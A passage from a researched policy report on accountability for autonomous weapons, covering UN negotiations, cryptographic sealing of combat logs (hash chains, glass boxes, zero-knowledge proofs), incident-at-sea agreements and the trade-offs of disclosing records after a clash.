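States disputed the paragraph on investigations. Russia wanted to delete it as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States said the paragraph presented a good practice as a legal obligation, and asked for "should" in place of "must". Pakistan and Ukraine replied that the duty to investigate already exists in customary law. The two sides may have differed more in tone than in substance. Turkey accepted the duty to investigate but objected that the text was starting to prescribe what kind of institution a state must have.

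On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft that dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report mentions none of the four concepts, and Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented the result at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations treaty's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary still included measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

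By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the treaty's parties, a majority. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Review Conference agreed on 21 November to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. No treaty currently requires an autonomous weapon to keep a log, though traceability could come up again in those talks.

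### Why none of this helps an opponent

Even if the July draft had become a treaty and both patrol boats' governments had joined, A would have had no right to see B's log. In early August, the chair suggested rewording the investigation paragraph to make clear that it covered a state's own use of these weapons, not incidents involving another state's. Pakistan defended the paragraph by stressing the word "internal", which left the choice of forum and procedure entirely to each government.

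Ukraine took a broader view, saying that the duty to investigate does not lie exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". Neither state asked for the records to be given to an opponent. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft encouraged states to exchange information only about how they conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and that exchange was voluntary and subject to national security.

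Such a treaty might also have covered only one of the two systems. The December draft applied to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. B's gun fits that description, but A's jammer might not, because it disrupts a radar without damaging anything. In that case, B would have had to make its system traceable but A would not, even though A's jamming led B to fire.

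The older rules have the same limits. The Political Declaration refers to a state's own defence personnel, and Directive 3000.09 concerns the Pentagon's own chain of command. B's navy could follow all of these rules, keep every field in the table and use the log to correct its jamming rule without telling A that the log exists. If B published the log, A would have to decide whether B's officers had altered it beforehand.

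## How a state could prove its records are genuine without revealing them

B's officers could largely answer that suspicion by giving an outsider a hash of the log soon after the clash. A hash is a short code computed from a record. It changes if any part of the record changes, and it does not reveal the record's content. If B published the log a year later, anyone could recompute the hash and check whether it matched.

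### Hashes, chains and timestamps

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, B's log gives the time of each event in milliseconds after noon. To get an entry's code, the system adds the previous code to the entry, squares the total, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no previous code, so the system adds nothing.

| Event | Entry | Code in the original log | Code if an officer moves the jamming to 3210 | Code if an officer deletes the lost link |
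|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to headquarters lost | 2900 | 305 | 305 | |
| Jamming detected | 3310 | 546 | 401 | 67 |
| Guns fire | 3420 | 484 | 970 | 754 |

An outsider who held only the number 484 would notice either change, because each code depends on all the entries before it. Engineers call this a hash chain.

The toy rule can produce only 499 different codes, so a cheat could find a false log whose code is 484 by trying about 500 versions. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one. Its output is always the same length, however long the record. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) shows it reducing the 39,808 words of Genesis to 64 characters.

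A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. If B hashed only the time of its first shot, A could use an ordinary computer to hash all 86.4 million milliseconds in the day within minutes and see which result matched B's. In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) found this weakness in their own prototype, which stored hashes of secret software flaws. B can prevent this attack by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until B reveals the record.

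Hashes can also date a record. If an outsider receives B's hash at 12:05, the record must have existed by then. To show that B didn't seal it earlier, the outsider can publish a random number at 12:00 for B to include when it seals the record. B must then have sealed the record between 12:00 and 12:05, although it could still have put old footage inside. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes using random numbers this way for arms-control declarations. The outsider doesn't have to be fully trustworthy. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes procedures that prevent false dating even if the time-stamping service helps the cheat.

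Checking a chain cannot reveal the loss of its newest entries. If B deleted the shots from the toy log, the remaining codes would be 305 and 546, and both would be correct. Entries can also be lost by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) repeatedly crashed a database that confirmed entries before safely storing them. Seven confirmed entries disappeared over five runs, yet every chain passed its check.

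In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions by an AI agent. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, all but the final entry. It never exposed a "fork", in which the owner keeps two complete versions of the log and later shows whichever is more convenient. When the researchers regularly posted hashes to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, they detected every fork. They estimated the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Rival states could use such a ledger without first agreeing on a neutral party to hold their hashes.

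### The glass-box scheme

The best-developed proposal for using hashes to check attacks comes from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wrote it for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restated it with some changes. For an armed drone, it would work like this:

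1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, a video of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record in its own "black box".
2. After the order to attack, a "glass box" at the station computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. The name refers to the box's open design, since all parties know its hardware and software.
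3. The station sends the hash and time over the control link to another glass box on the drone. That box also detects the shot, notes its time and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
4. An international body collects the hashes during inspections or through a secure channel. Anyone who stole its collection would get only meaningless characters.
5. Months later, the body asks for some of the original records, choosing attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again and compares them.

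The paired boxes make it harder to invent an order after the shot. The order's recorded time must be earlier than the shot's, and the station's hash on the drone shows that the station and drone were in contact. But if the time between the order and the shot is less than the combined clock error of the two boxes, the recorded times do not show which came first.

A weapon that destroys itself also destroys its glass box. In Altmann's variant for such weapons, the weapon sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes. This is much weaker evidence, because one station could fabricate both. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need work.

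The scheme is meant to prove that a human ordered an attack. Gubrud and Altmann chose this aim because the same drone can often attack with or without human control, depending on its software, and its owner could change the software minutes after an inspection. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore argued for checking that people had controlled each use of force, rather than trying to show that a weapon had no autonomous mode. The evidence is better at showing that someone gave an order than that the person exercised any judgment, because an operator who approved every target the computer suggested would still leave a valid record.

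### What two rival forces would have to add

The original scheme would reveal little about the clash between the patrol boats. B's gun fired automatically, so there was no order to record. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences of this kind from the ban, but wanted glass boxes to show that an accountable person was supervising them. In 2024 Altmann listed whether to include such defences as a question for further study. The drone's approach, B's radar lock and A's jamming would leave no hash, because none was an attack with a weapon.

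Both navies would therefore have to seal their whole logs, including the quiet periods. Each boat's glass box could deposit a hash every minute and link it to the previous one. At 32 bytes for each hash and eight for the time, each boat would deposit about 58 kilobytes a day.

Investigators would also need a way to read a few seconds of the log without seeing the rest. The box could hash each second separately, then combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until one hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and only its final hash would leave the boat. To reveal one second, B would hand over that second's data and six other hashes, enough to recompute the final hash while keeping the other 59 seconds secret.

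The clocks on the two boats would have to be comparable, because the time on a hash shows only when the box sealed that minute's records, not which boat acted first within the minute. Clocks each accurate to within 50 milliseconds could not settle the order of events 80 milliseconds apart, as in the earlier example, but clocks accurate to within 20 could. The boxes would need to check their clocks against a common reference and log the result.

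The two governments would also need rules about which period to open. Otherwise, B might start with A's jamming and leave out its own radar lock, while A might ask for hours of radar data to learn how far B can see. They could agree in advance to open both boats' records for the same period, for example from the first radar contact until one minute after the last shot, and list the fields each must disclose.

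With these additions, each side would have to commit to its account before seeing the other's. If B wanted to invent a hostile move by the drone, it would have to guess what the drone's sensors had recorded. The investigators of Korean Air Lines flight 007 could test the Soviet tapes because two other governments held matching recordings, but the Soviet government had heard some of those recordings before it released its tapes.

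### Ways to defeat the seals

A hash cannot show that a record was true when the box sealed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system cannot guarantee new entries once an adversary controls the computer that makes them. B's officers could feed a false missile track into the combat system, and its hash would still match later. So would the hash of a wrong reading from a faulty sensor. Until the hash leaves the boat, officers could also try to replace the whole log. If an inspector collected hashes once a month, the evidence could depend for weeks on nobody having broken into the box. A ship can easily send 40 bytes a minute, unless it is keeping radio silence.

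An engagement that nobody logged is harder to expose. Sealing the records of quiet periods helps. Philippe and colleagues take a similar approach in a scheme for North Korean nuclear sites. They divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points and give each point a place in a Merkle tree, even if nothing is there. If the United States suspected a site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there. In the same way, A could ask B to open its record for the second in which A says it came under fire. If that record was empty, B would have committed itself to a denial that A's recordings or shell fragments could contradict.

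B could also stop the recorder. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a paper on logging by smart devices, deals with this by having the receiver expect a valid closing hash for each period. According to the paper, an attacker can still tamper with the device, but not discreetly. On a warship, however, battle damage could also cause a closing hash to be missing.

A stricter remedy stops a system from acting until it has stored a record. Shaw tested this in software that approves or refuses actions by AI agents. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, every decision that reached an agent was in the log. But if a gun could not fire because its recorder had failed, its crew could die. Navies would be more likely to accept the looser mode in Shaw's system, which lets the action go ahead and leaves a marker for the missing decision.

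Shaw's log also contained 4,548 decisions that arrived too late and 287 that never arrived. A logged order therefore doesn't prove that anyone carried it out, which is a good reason to put another recorder on the weapon.

Weapons that a state never registers have no glass boxes, so the treaty body would have to find these weapons through inspections, satellite images, witnesses or the forensic examination of wreckage. A's sealed log could help by showing shots that no registered weapon on B's side had fired. The boxes are another weak point. Reinhold and colleagues rejected secure processors for their own system because states would have to trust the countries that made them. An open design only partly solves this problem, because someone still has to manufacture the chips.

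A state can also refuse to open its records. Hashes cannot prevent this, but they make the refusal more informative. In the earlier example of selective publication, with 30 percent of recordings lost by accident, A's silence implied a chance of about 77 percent that A had moved first. If a hash proved that the recording had existed, and copies ashore cut the risk of loss to 1 percent, the same silence would imply a 99 percent chance. But if A also withheld half of the recordings that would clear it, to protect its radar secrets, the chance would be only about 66 percent.

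Even a cooperative state might take months to let others check its records. Altmann proposes waiting until the data no longer matter to the fighting, which would probably not take much longer than a year. That is soon enough to correct B's jamming rule, but too late for a government deciding overnight whether to retaliate.

### The dispute over verifying AI in weapons

Other proposals try to check the weapon itself. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt described five methods.

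| Method | What inspectors would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Read only the code of parts that an AI must not control, such as weapon release, and trace where their instructions come from | Many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up this way |
| Chip inspection | Look for processors specialised for AI | Ordinary processors can run AI too, especially on small drones |
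| Code hashing | Keep a hash of the approved software and compare it at the next visit | A mismatch shows that the code has changed, but not how |
| Code obfuscation | Keep a working but scrambled copy of the code for comparison | In 2021 experts could unscramble the best versions in about a day |
| Radiation monitoring | Fit a sensor that learns the electromagnetic signals of the approved software and reports any change | Wear, jamming and power lines also affect the signals |

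Radiation monitoring has some experimental support, because researchers used a nearly identical method to detect malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt proposes fitting the monitors to weapons, where conditions would be much harder.

Code hashing is the most useful of the five for diagnosing a clash. If B lodged a hash of its fire-control software before each patrol, it could later prove that investigators were rerunning the version that had fired. A model that learns during a mission would need a new hash after every update.

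The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, was more pessimistic. In 2021 its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission opposed a global ban, but it wanted the US government to develop ways to verify future agreements without revealing operational secrets.

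Altmann cites that judgment and replies that verification is possible after an attack. But Altmann agrees that inspectors could practically never confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack by itself, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes a middle position, that verification would be difficult but might be feasible in some cases, for example through intrusive inspections or limits on computing hardware.

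Mittelsteadt quotes a standard for verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, under which a state must detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. A check that comes months later would often fail this test, because a country could win a short war with banned weapons first. It might still deter a government that fears exposure. The evidence does not fully support Altmann's title, since the article calls for the glass boxes to be developed and tested and for a systematic study of cheating. The commission's judgment still describes current practice better, but it is not a good reason to think that the problem has no solution.

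### Answering one question without opening the logs

A government would have less of an excuse to withhold its records as military secrets if it could answer questions about them without showing them. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else. For example, B could try to prove that the log matching a particular hash contains no human command to fire in the hour before the shots. B's computer would check the hidden log and produce a short proof, and A's computer would check the proof against the hash. If the log did contain such a command, B would have no practical way to produce a valid proof. The proof would not rule out a command that was never logged, such as an order the captain shouted across the bridge.

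*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a working prototype, designed by Perry and Daniil Zhukov, that uses such proofs. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed entries that record events such as repairs and moves. With each new entry, the owner sends a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for instance that a rail journey took between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train, the owner cannot produce the normal proof and must declare and explain an exception. At agreed intervals, each country can ask the other to open selected fields.

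Because neither country trusts the other's cryptography, the system combines an American hash with a Russian one, so a cheater would have to break both. Preparing and generating a proof took about 37 minutes on average, but checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for warhead movements, but a proof about a naval clash would be a much larger task. A warhead entry has only eleven fields, while a boat's tracks and decisions might fill six megabytes a minute.

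The passport system also relies on truthful national databases. Perry argues that both countries have good reasons to keep them accurate, because a false entry could lead to a lost warhead and satellites might expose the falsehood. The argument is less convincing for a combat log, since a false account of four seconds at sea would carry neither risk for its owner.

Secure joint computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data and learn nothing but the result. A and B could each enter the time of their first shot and their clock error, and the calculation would return "A first", "B first" or "too close to tell". In the earlier example, where the two shots were recorded 200 milliseconds apart, both would learn only that the order was too close to tell. But either could lie about its time, so the calculation would also have to check each entry against a hash lodged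 earlier.

Reinhold and colleagues designed such a calculation for governments that hoard software flaws to use in cyberattacks. Each government would learn which of its flaws another government also held, without revealing the rest. The researchers estimated the running time with a random calculation of the same size on five servers. Five states with up to 500 flaws each would need about 31 minutes, and fifteen states with 1,000 each would need more than eight hours. Both times would be acceptable for a weekly check.

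Neither method has moved beyond proposals and prototypes in arms control. According to Perry, the physicist Richard Garwin suggested sealed declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe in 1990, and a US National Academies report recommended hashes for warhead declarations in 2005. The warhead system got as far as a demonstration to the US State Department in 2023. Reinhold and colleagues listed a trial between governments as future work.

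## How rival states could exchange data after an incident

Rival armed forces discussed incidents through attachés, annual meetings and telephone links decades before anyone proposed zero-knowledge proofs for the purpose. Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to lower the risk of unintended conflict, such as notification, information exchange or rules of conduct. Most of these measures concern how ships and aircraft should behave, and few require states to hand over records.

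### What existing agreements exchange

The model for most current proposals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972. Their navies had confronted each other dangerously through much of the 1960s, with deliberate bumping, low passes by aircraft and mock attacks. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction for American crews, lists the agreement's prohibitions, which include simulating an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, shining searchlights at its bridge and deliberately interfering with its communications. Crews also announce their manoeuvres in a shared code of signals. The agreement sets no minimum distances, because the Soviets accepted the American preference for general rules, according to the U.S. Naval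 Institute.

The instruction also describes what American officers collect after an incident. The ship or aircraft first sends a short report with the signals exchanged and the position, course, speed, bearing and range of the units involved. Naval staff can use this report to discuss the incident with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. Within 15 working days, the unit adds a written chronology, video or photographs, a chart reconstructing the movements, and an explanation of anything that contradicts its earlier reports. Officers prepare these files for alleged American violations too. The files are the basis for discussion at an annual review with the Russian navy.

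Nearly everything in such a file describes movement visible from outside. The instruction recommends wide shots with part of the photographer's own ship in the foreground, and says the close-ups that intelligence officers want are of little value. It also says that incident details normally need not be classified. If the two patrol boats' navies had such an agreement, A's file would show where the drone flew and B's would show when the guns fired. Neither file would have to include the two-kilometre rule, the jamming rule or the clock error, and each navy would choose the evidence that best supported its own case. Leaving out such rules mattered less in 1972, when captains ordered nearly every manoeuvre and an admiral could order them to stop.

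A second agreement, on dangerous military activities, took effect in 1990 and extended the idea to land and territorial waters. It requires the two sides to "exchange appropriate information" about incidents but lets them decide what is appropriate. One clause, quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), covers a problem similar to A's jamming. A force that detects harmful interference with its command networks may tell the other side, which must stop if it finds that its own activities are the cause. This procedure is sensible for interference that lasts an hour, but in the patrol boats' exchange, the guns would have fired before anyone contacted the other side.

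The United States and China have weaker arrangements. In January 1998 they agreed to hold consultations on maritime safety, as FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* records, and in 2014 they added a memorandum on safe behaviour in air and sea encounters. The 1998 agreement faced its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan and the Chinese pilot died. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the EP-3 for three months. Officers discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement that September, but the two sides never published a joint account.

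In June 2000, the American and Russian presidents signed a memorandum to create the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would work in one building and share what their early-warning satellites and radars detected of missile launches, such as the time, place and direction. The two countries had tried something similar for a few weeks in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case computer faults set off false alarms. The Moscow centre never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability. Its design is still useful because each side would have shared its conclusions about a launch while keeping the raw sensor signals. Even so, each could have learned something about the other's sensors from which launches the other side reported late or missed.

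Accident inquiries under ICAO's rules come closest to a shared audit trail. The state where an airliner crashes leads the inquiry, and the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives with access to the evidence. But the convention behind these rules excludes military aircraft. An inquiry can get the airliner's recorders under the rules, but it can get data from a fighter that shot the airliner down only if the fighter's government chooses to cooperate. In the case of Korean Air Lines flight 007, it took nine years for the government to do so.

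### Whether the 1972 agreement reduced incidents

The people who ran the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement thought it worked. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that US Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. These examples are better evidence than general praise because they link particular complaints to particular changes, although Lehman was partly responsible for the policy he was describing.

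Historians and lawyers differ on how much the agreement reduced incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports a substantial fall in the first decade but gives no yearly counts. Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), judges that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not end. This fits the record better than Pedrozo's (2012) claim that the agreement all but eliminated unsafe conduct for forty years. American officials alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April 1980 alone, all against the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped American vessels.

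Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues that the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation". That claim is compatible with a real fall in collisions, since two navies can stop ramming each other and remain just as hostile. It is harder to say how much of the fall the agreement caused, because the two governments signed it at the same summit as their first major nuclear arms treaties, and better relations might have reduced collisions anyway.

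The years after 1979 are a partial test, because relations worsened while the reviews continued. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Harlan County incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the 1980 meeting. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Americans should use the review because it was the mechanism for seeking redress. Two weeks later, their delegation was in Moscow. In 1983, Soviet ships obstructed the search for the wreckage of flight 007. According to the admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, the obstruction stopped after the Americans protested through the agreement's procedure.

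An American delegate attributed this to the Soviet navy's pride in a bilateral relationship that set it apart from the other Soviet services. A future data agreement might therefore last longer if it gave a professional body on each side a reason to defend it. However, the reviews had a narrower task than diagnosing a clash. To end a dangerous practice, the two navies had to agree often enough on what had happened, but they did not need to examine each other's motives.

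### Proposals for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). States would adopt rules for how autonomous craft behave near each other, share information about plans to deploy them in disputed areas, and consult through military channels, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress. They chose conduct rules because outsiders can observe a drone's behaviour without inspecting its code. Their outline does not include exchanging records after an incident.

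They also suggest that a government could act alone by declaring that its autonomous craft will fire only if someone fires on them first. If every state did so, and every system followed the rule, no system would start a fight. But the rule would need to specify whether jamming counts as an attack. In the case of the patrol boats, B's officers could say that B shot second if jamming counts, and A's officers could deny it if jamming does not. Each navy might have programmed its own answer long before the boats met.

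One existing proposal is for autonomous craft to signal their level of autonomy with paint, lights or radio broadcasts. If the broadcast also carried an identity number and the time, both sides' receivers would log the same message, and investigators could use it to match the two sets of records and compare their clocks. A navy would accept this only where it did not mind revealing a craft's position, probably on routine patrols rather than in combat.

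In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) focuses more on what happens after an accident. Kahn's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would guide the governments involved, offer them ways to avoid an unwanted war, and provide a basic mechanism of responsibility. It would include protocols to "maximize transparency", which could mean anything from making a telephone call to sharing a copy of a log.

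Shugart focuses on uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Pacific and proposes measures in stages. The United States would first declare that it will follow certain rules, and its allies and partners would adopt matching measures. It would then negotiate minimal measures through the existing US-China maritime consultations, and later a fuller set. The measures would include radio frequencies on which crewed and uncrewed craft can communicate, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, and a promise not to blind the sensors or disrupt the control links that uncrewed craft need to navigate safely. Shugart also recommends standard signals and a way for a craft to show that its operators have lost control of it.

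The promise about sensors would forbid B from jamming the drone's navigation but not A from jamming B's fire-control radar, because B has a crew. A loss-of-control signal could help B treat a straying drone as an accident, unless A sent the signal to disguise a probe.

The study raises the question of how states might share the results of accidents, but its main recommendations concern conduct and communication. Shugart argues that rivals should avoid promises they cannot check, because suspicion of cheating would destroy what trust they have.

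| Fact about an uncrewed craft | Whether a rival can readily check it |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and height, if sensors can detect it | Yes |
| Everyday behaviour towards other craft | Yes |
| Markings and lights | Yes, by eye |
| Identity and position broadcasts | Yes, by comparison with other sensors |
| Whether it carries weapons, and of what type | For some craft, by eye |
| Whether software or a remote pilot is in control | No |
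| When it would use force in an emergency | No |
| Which state owns it, or whether a contractor operates it | No |
| How many such craft are in an area | No |
| How the owner would react to its loss | No |
| Whether it carries a nuclear weapon | No |

A's own sensors would already have recorded most of the facts that Shugart considers checkable. The facts A most needs are harder to check, such as whether a person was in control of B's weapon and what would make it fire. An agreement limited to checkable facts might prevent some clashes, but after a clash it would add little to A's own record. If each side had sealed its records at the time of the incident, a few of the other facts could become checkable, including whether the weapon's log shows a human order.

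Shugart also tested the options in a tabletop exercise about a crisis. The study warns that governments might set such measures aside in a full-blown crisis, because shooting down a drone can be a limited step that kills no one. The proposed agreement would therefore let either side suspend every measure except those on nuclear weapons.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied the question more broadly. Its report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), which followed an earlier one classifying the risks of AI, lists ten kinds of possible measure. Delegates from a range of states scored them from 1 (none) to 4 (high) at a workshop in May 2024. The table shows some of the averages.

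| Measure | Political acceptability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international mechanism for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| United Nations expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

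The list includes an incident-reporting mechanism or database only as an example of a measure states could develop, and it does not specify what a report should contain. Some delegates also suggested a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. Nobody scored an exchange of incident records, but the scores for other measures are discouraging. Delegates most favoured measures each state could take alone and non-binding talks, and least favoured new bodies. An office that could demand combat logs would be a new body with much greater powers. Puscas cautions that the scores illustrate the views of those present, not those of all states.

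### Reasons to withhold a log

From B's log, A would learn how far away B can detect a small drone and what makes B shoot. A's analysts could learn some of this by provoking B, but that would be slow and dangerous. Suppose they have 32 plausible versions of B's rules for opening fire. Each provocation shows only whether B fires, so even a well-designed one cannot be relied on to eliminate more than half of the remaining versions. They might need five provocations to find the right version (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). If the log recorded which rule B followed, they could find it after a single incident.

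An agreement that required state B to disclose its log after every clash would reward state A for causing one. Shugart notes that a rival may already provoke an uncrewed craft into reacting to observe its programming or the training of its remote pilots. Requiring A to disclose its own log for the same period would reduce the temptation, because that log would show who had sent a drone and on what course. Some temptation would remain, because A's officers could keep the reason for the flight out of the log by discussing it only in unrecorded conversations.

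Withholding data is also risky, because a rival may interpret silence as guilt. The rival might then retaliate against a government that was only trying to hide its radar's range.

The choice depends on how much each disclosure calms the rival and how much it reveals. Suppose that B would lose 100 units if A retaliated and that each option would have the effects below. The numbers are invented.

| What B does | Chance that A retaliates | Expected loss from retaliation | Loss from revealed secrets | Total |
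|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives A the full log | 4% | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Answers one narrow question | 6% | 6 | 1 | 7 |

With these numbers, B would rather stay silent than hand over the log, although the log would do more to prevent a war. B would choose the narrow answer if the agreement allowed it. Demanding complete transparency could therefore produce less information than asking only for the narrow answer.

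Honest reports can also do harm if they are wrong. States that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on relevant activities every year, but Puscas describes the reports as scant and inconsistent, mainly because governments are unwilling to report and partly because they lack trained staff. Some reports contain errors caused by deadlines or poor coordination between agencies, and a rival might take such an error for a lie. After a clash at sea, B's first account might give the wrong time for the jamming because nobody had yet corrected the clock. An agreement should let states correct their accounts, just as the US Navy asks units to explain discrepancies with their earlier reports.

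### Ways to make disclosure cheaper

The simplest remedy is for B to delay sharing its log. If B waited a year, it could replace the two-kilometre rule before A read about it. The log would still show an investigator how B's system used to behave, but it would be less useful for planning another attack. Radar hardware changes more slowly than software, however, so a year's delay would do little to protect B's detection range. The log would also arrive too late to calm a crisis. To address this, the two sides could exchange a statement over a hotline within the hour, for instance that nobody ordered the shots, and check the log much later. The early statement would be more credible if B knew that an inspector would eventually compare it with records B had already sealed.

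Answering a narrow question would reveal less. "Did a person order the first shot?" can be answered in one word without revealing anything about the radar, and the answer bears directly on whether the attack was deliberate. It might do so without ruling out any of the 32 versions of B's firing rules. The two governments would have to agree on a short list of questions before any incident, because afterwards each would propose only questions whose answers suited it. They would also need to limit how many questions each side may ask, since a long series of individually harmless answers can together reveal the whole rule.

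A fixed procedure would also make disclosure seem less like an admission of fault. The American instruction distinguishes talks with the Russian attaché from diplomatic protests, and both navies expect the annual review to cover their own conduct. If the same questions followed every encounter within an agreed distance, answering them would not imply guilt, and only a refusal to answer would draw attention.

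A trusted intermediary could read records that neither rival would show to the other. French investigators did something like this when they decoded flight 007's recorders with the governments concerned taking part. For a combat log, the intermediary would have to be more discreet. It might hold the sealed records, examine the originals in a closed room, and publish only the answers to the agreed questions. It would be hard to find someone who understands the software and whom both sides trust. A neutral state might have its own spies, and one side's spies would have good reason to target an expert able to read the other's firing logic.

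Before the first annual review in 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, told its members to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". The Soviets had little reason to fear that answering a question about a collision would reveal secrets about the rest of their fleet. Investigators of a software failure would find Weinel's instruction harder to follow, because the cause they are looking for is often itself a secret.

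Governments could also begin with their allies. Shugart recommends Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea as early partners for rules of conduct on uncrewed craft. Such a group could agree on a log format, test the list of post-collision questions in an exercise, and learn how much the answers reveal. This would be useful preparation, but it would not produce any records from the rival. China might also think its opponents had designed the format for their own benefit.

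That concern would add to an existing disagreement about verification. According to Shugart, Chinese experts tend to think that inspections favour the stronger side and that trust has to come before verification. American officials usually expect verification to create trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, which is a reason to place any intermediary in an international body.

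### Oversight in earlier treaties

Past arms control treaties give some idea of how often states accept outside checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It sorts them into four levels of oversight: independent verification, reports by the states themselves, consultation, and no oversight. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the treaties, had no oversight.

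They also found that states reached 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures come from a two-day research event and need some care. The count gives a minor regional pact the same weight as a treaty on thousands of warheads. One heading also turns 40 percent of agreements into 40 percent of "all regulated weapons", which the data do not show. The article lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s as examples of independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked those mainly with their own satellites. Although satellites can count missile silos, they cannot reveal a patrol boat's firing rules. An exchange of logs would need one of the two stronger kinds of oversight, and Wan and colleagues'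 figures suggest that states have almost stopped agreeing to the strongest kind.

The article recommends that willing states write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as they did for cluster munitions in a process that began in 2007. The cluster munitions treaty gained 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. This approach can establish a norm against a weapon, but it is much less suited to exchanging incident data, because an exchange is of little use unless the rival takes part.

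### The channels in use today

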